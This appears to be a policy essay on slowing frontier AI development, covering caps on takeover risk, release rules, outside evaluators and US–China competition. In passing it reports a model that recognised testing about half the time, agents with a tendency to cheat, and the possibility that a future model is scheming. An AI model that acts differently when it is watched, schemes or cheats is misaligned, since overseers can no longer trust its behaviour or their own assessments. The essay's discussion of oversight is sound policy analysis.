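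The group's August example shows how difficult it would be to run well. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would cap the average. If an 18-month race carried a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, the group thought the United States might get this down to 40% on its own without falling behind China. It translated this into a limit of roughly 1% a month, assuming three companies. Over 18 months, three companies at the limit would run a total risk of

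1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

But the aim is to lengthen the period. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and the limit would have to fall to about 0.57% to keep the total at 40%. The group admits that either figure is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 0.57%. As in the earlier example of ten safety tests, their estimate would depend heavily on a guess about whether the tests shared a flaw. An assessor under pressure from a company could approve almost any model by changing that guess. A threshold therefore relies on the overall safety assessment, which is the part of automated alignment research that people are least able to check.

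The effect of a rule on releasing models would depend heavily on whether it required evidence of safety to allow a release or evidence of danger to block one. Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Of these two rules, only the one requiring evidence of safety would have stopped the release.

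thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't satisfy with a worthless one. The newsletter notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law, SB 53, and another that it uses for its own decisions. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models. He expects disputed judgements but thinks companies would make worse ones about their own products.

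### What evaluators can and cannot do

An evaluator with employee-level access could see whether a company was using a new model for capability research before a 14-day wait was over. The evaluator could also check chip use against a compute cap, or find test results that the company had left out of its safety case. Evaluators would shorten the time a company could race before its rivals noticed, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

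In Gan's model, the White House Accord's audits do not slow the race by themselves, though better safety work could still lower the risk. Even forcing every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54% while they keep racing. With a common limit on capability research, the chance falls to about 4%.

Someone must also be able to act on what the evaluators find. Amodei welcomes voluntary commitments but warns that one company breaking them could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If evaluators can only publish a report, a company may accept a week of bad press to avoid a month's delay.

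### How long the United States could slow down alone

The most common objection to all these measures is that China would not follow them. President Trump has said slowing down would let China catch up rapidly, and Beijing called the American companies' proposals "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American algorithms and by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The American companies might even widen their lead if they used the time to prevent theft, since a rival that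 steals a model catches up at once.

thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly if the question is whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself after catching up. Nobody has tested this. But if a year is about right, a 90-day waiting period is affordable, while the full effect of a strict compute cap would use up most of the lead.

Amodei wants the United States to lengthen its lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation, InfoCom reports. These measures could give American companies more time, but they might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

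Lifland believes a lead of this size is not enough. He expects that aligning superintelligence with high confidence will take many years of slower progress, even with AI doing much of the research, so he thinks the United States needs an international agreement. He would prefer that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

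An agreement would need much stronger checks than a domestic law, because a government can hide a data centre more easily than a company can. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the network traffic between chips, and modified chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. It also warns that chips would pile up unused during a long agreement. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries could use them all at once, and progress might be faster than if nobody had paused.

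Under the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Semafor says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale". Amodei's version is more gradual. NDTV Profit describes four levels of agreement: bans on uses such as biological weapons, safety tests before release, limits on self-improvement and, finally, limits on the general pace of development. He considers the early levels far more achievable. The two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but doesn't restrict anything.

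### Other objections to slowing down

David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Clark and Amodei believe what they say. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, was also sceptical, complaining of a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement after Anthropic called for a pause in June.

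Whatever the executives' motives, a waiting period would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals. The leading companies could more easily turn rules about who may test models to their own advantage, because regulators would need their help to write the tests.

Slowing down would also postpone AI's benefits. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a Noahpinion essay from the Institute for Progress think tank, mentions new cures and abundant robotic labour. Suppose that future models would lead to treatments that saved 600,000 lives a year. A two-month delay in getting them would mean 100,000 more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the delay would on average save more lives than it lost as long as it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 80,000. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would put the reduction at zero and oppose the delay.

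The loss would be smaller if people could get more out of the models they already have. All these measures would let people keep using existing models, which 80,000 Hours argues could still transform science and medicine. A compute cap would even push companies to serve more customers with the chips they could no longer use for capability research.

Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but a statute requiring one would avoid the problem because each company would be obeying the law. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei has also suggested that governments host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. A narrow exemption might allow companies to agree on a 90-day wait but not on prices.

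Häggström thinks all of this is too timid. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour achieves little and the driver needs to stop. He also criticises Anthropic for proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone while adopting only 14 itself. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should hold off regardless of what its rivals do.

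Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi points out that he doesn't explain how he would find out, or say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. In the economic models, one company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. But the models leave out the effect Häggström's side hopes for most, that a leading company's decision to stop would alarm the public and governments enough to make others stop too.

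### What the extra time has to be used for

Two extra months could make the world safer or only postpone the same accident, depending on what researchers learn in that time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. At that rate, two months would remove about 16% and two weeks about 4%. He chose the rate to match the AI Futures Project's guess about what regulation could achieve, so these figures only illustrate how the benefit grows with more time.

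Money cannot fully replace time in Gan's model. Quadrupling safety's share of computing power makes researchers learn only 1.5 times as fast. That is plausible for alignment, where people have to make judgements that AI can't yet speed up.

In September, Amodei named four uses for a slowdown: better day-to-day security and monitoring, alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better testing. Companies can most easily show results in security and monitoring. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its pretraining delay. This is useful, but even fixing every issue would not show whether a company's next model was scheming.

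For automated alignment research, the most valuable work makes the next safety assessment harder to fool. Researchers could build a test that doesn't depend on the model's chain of thought. They could plant errors in AI-written research and measure how many the reviewers miss, or test agents in the large groups they will work in. Human experts could also redo, without the help of the model being assessed, the few studies that matter most to the assessment.

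Developers also need time to act on the results. If a test produces a warning on day 85 of a 90-day wait, researchers have five days to find the cause, retrain the model and test it again. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI spent three days repairing a flaw in its systems but did not correct the agents' tendency to cheat. A waiting period would be more useful if evaluators could pause the countdown when they found a problem and resume it only after the developer had explained why the model misbehaved.
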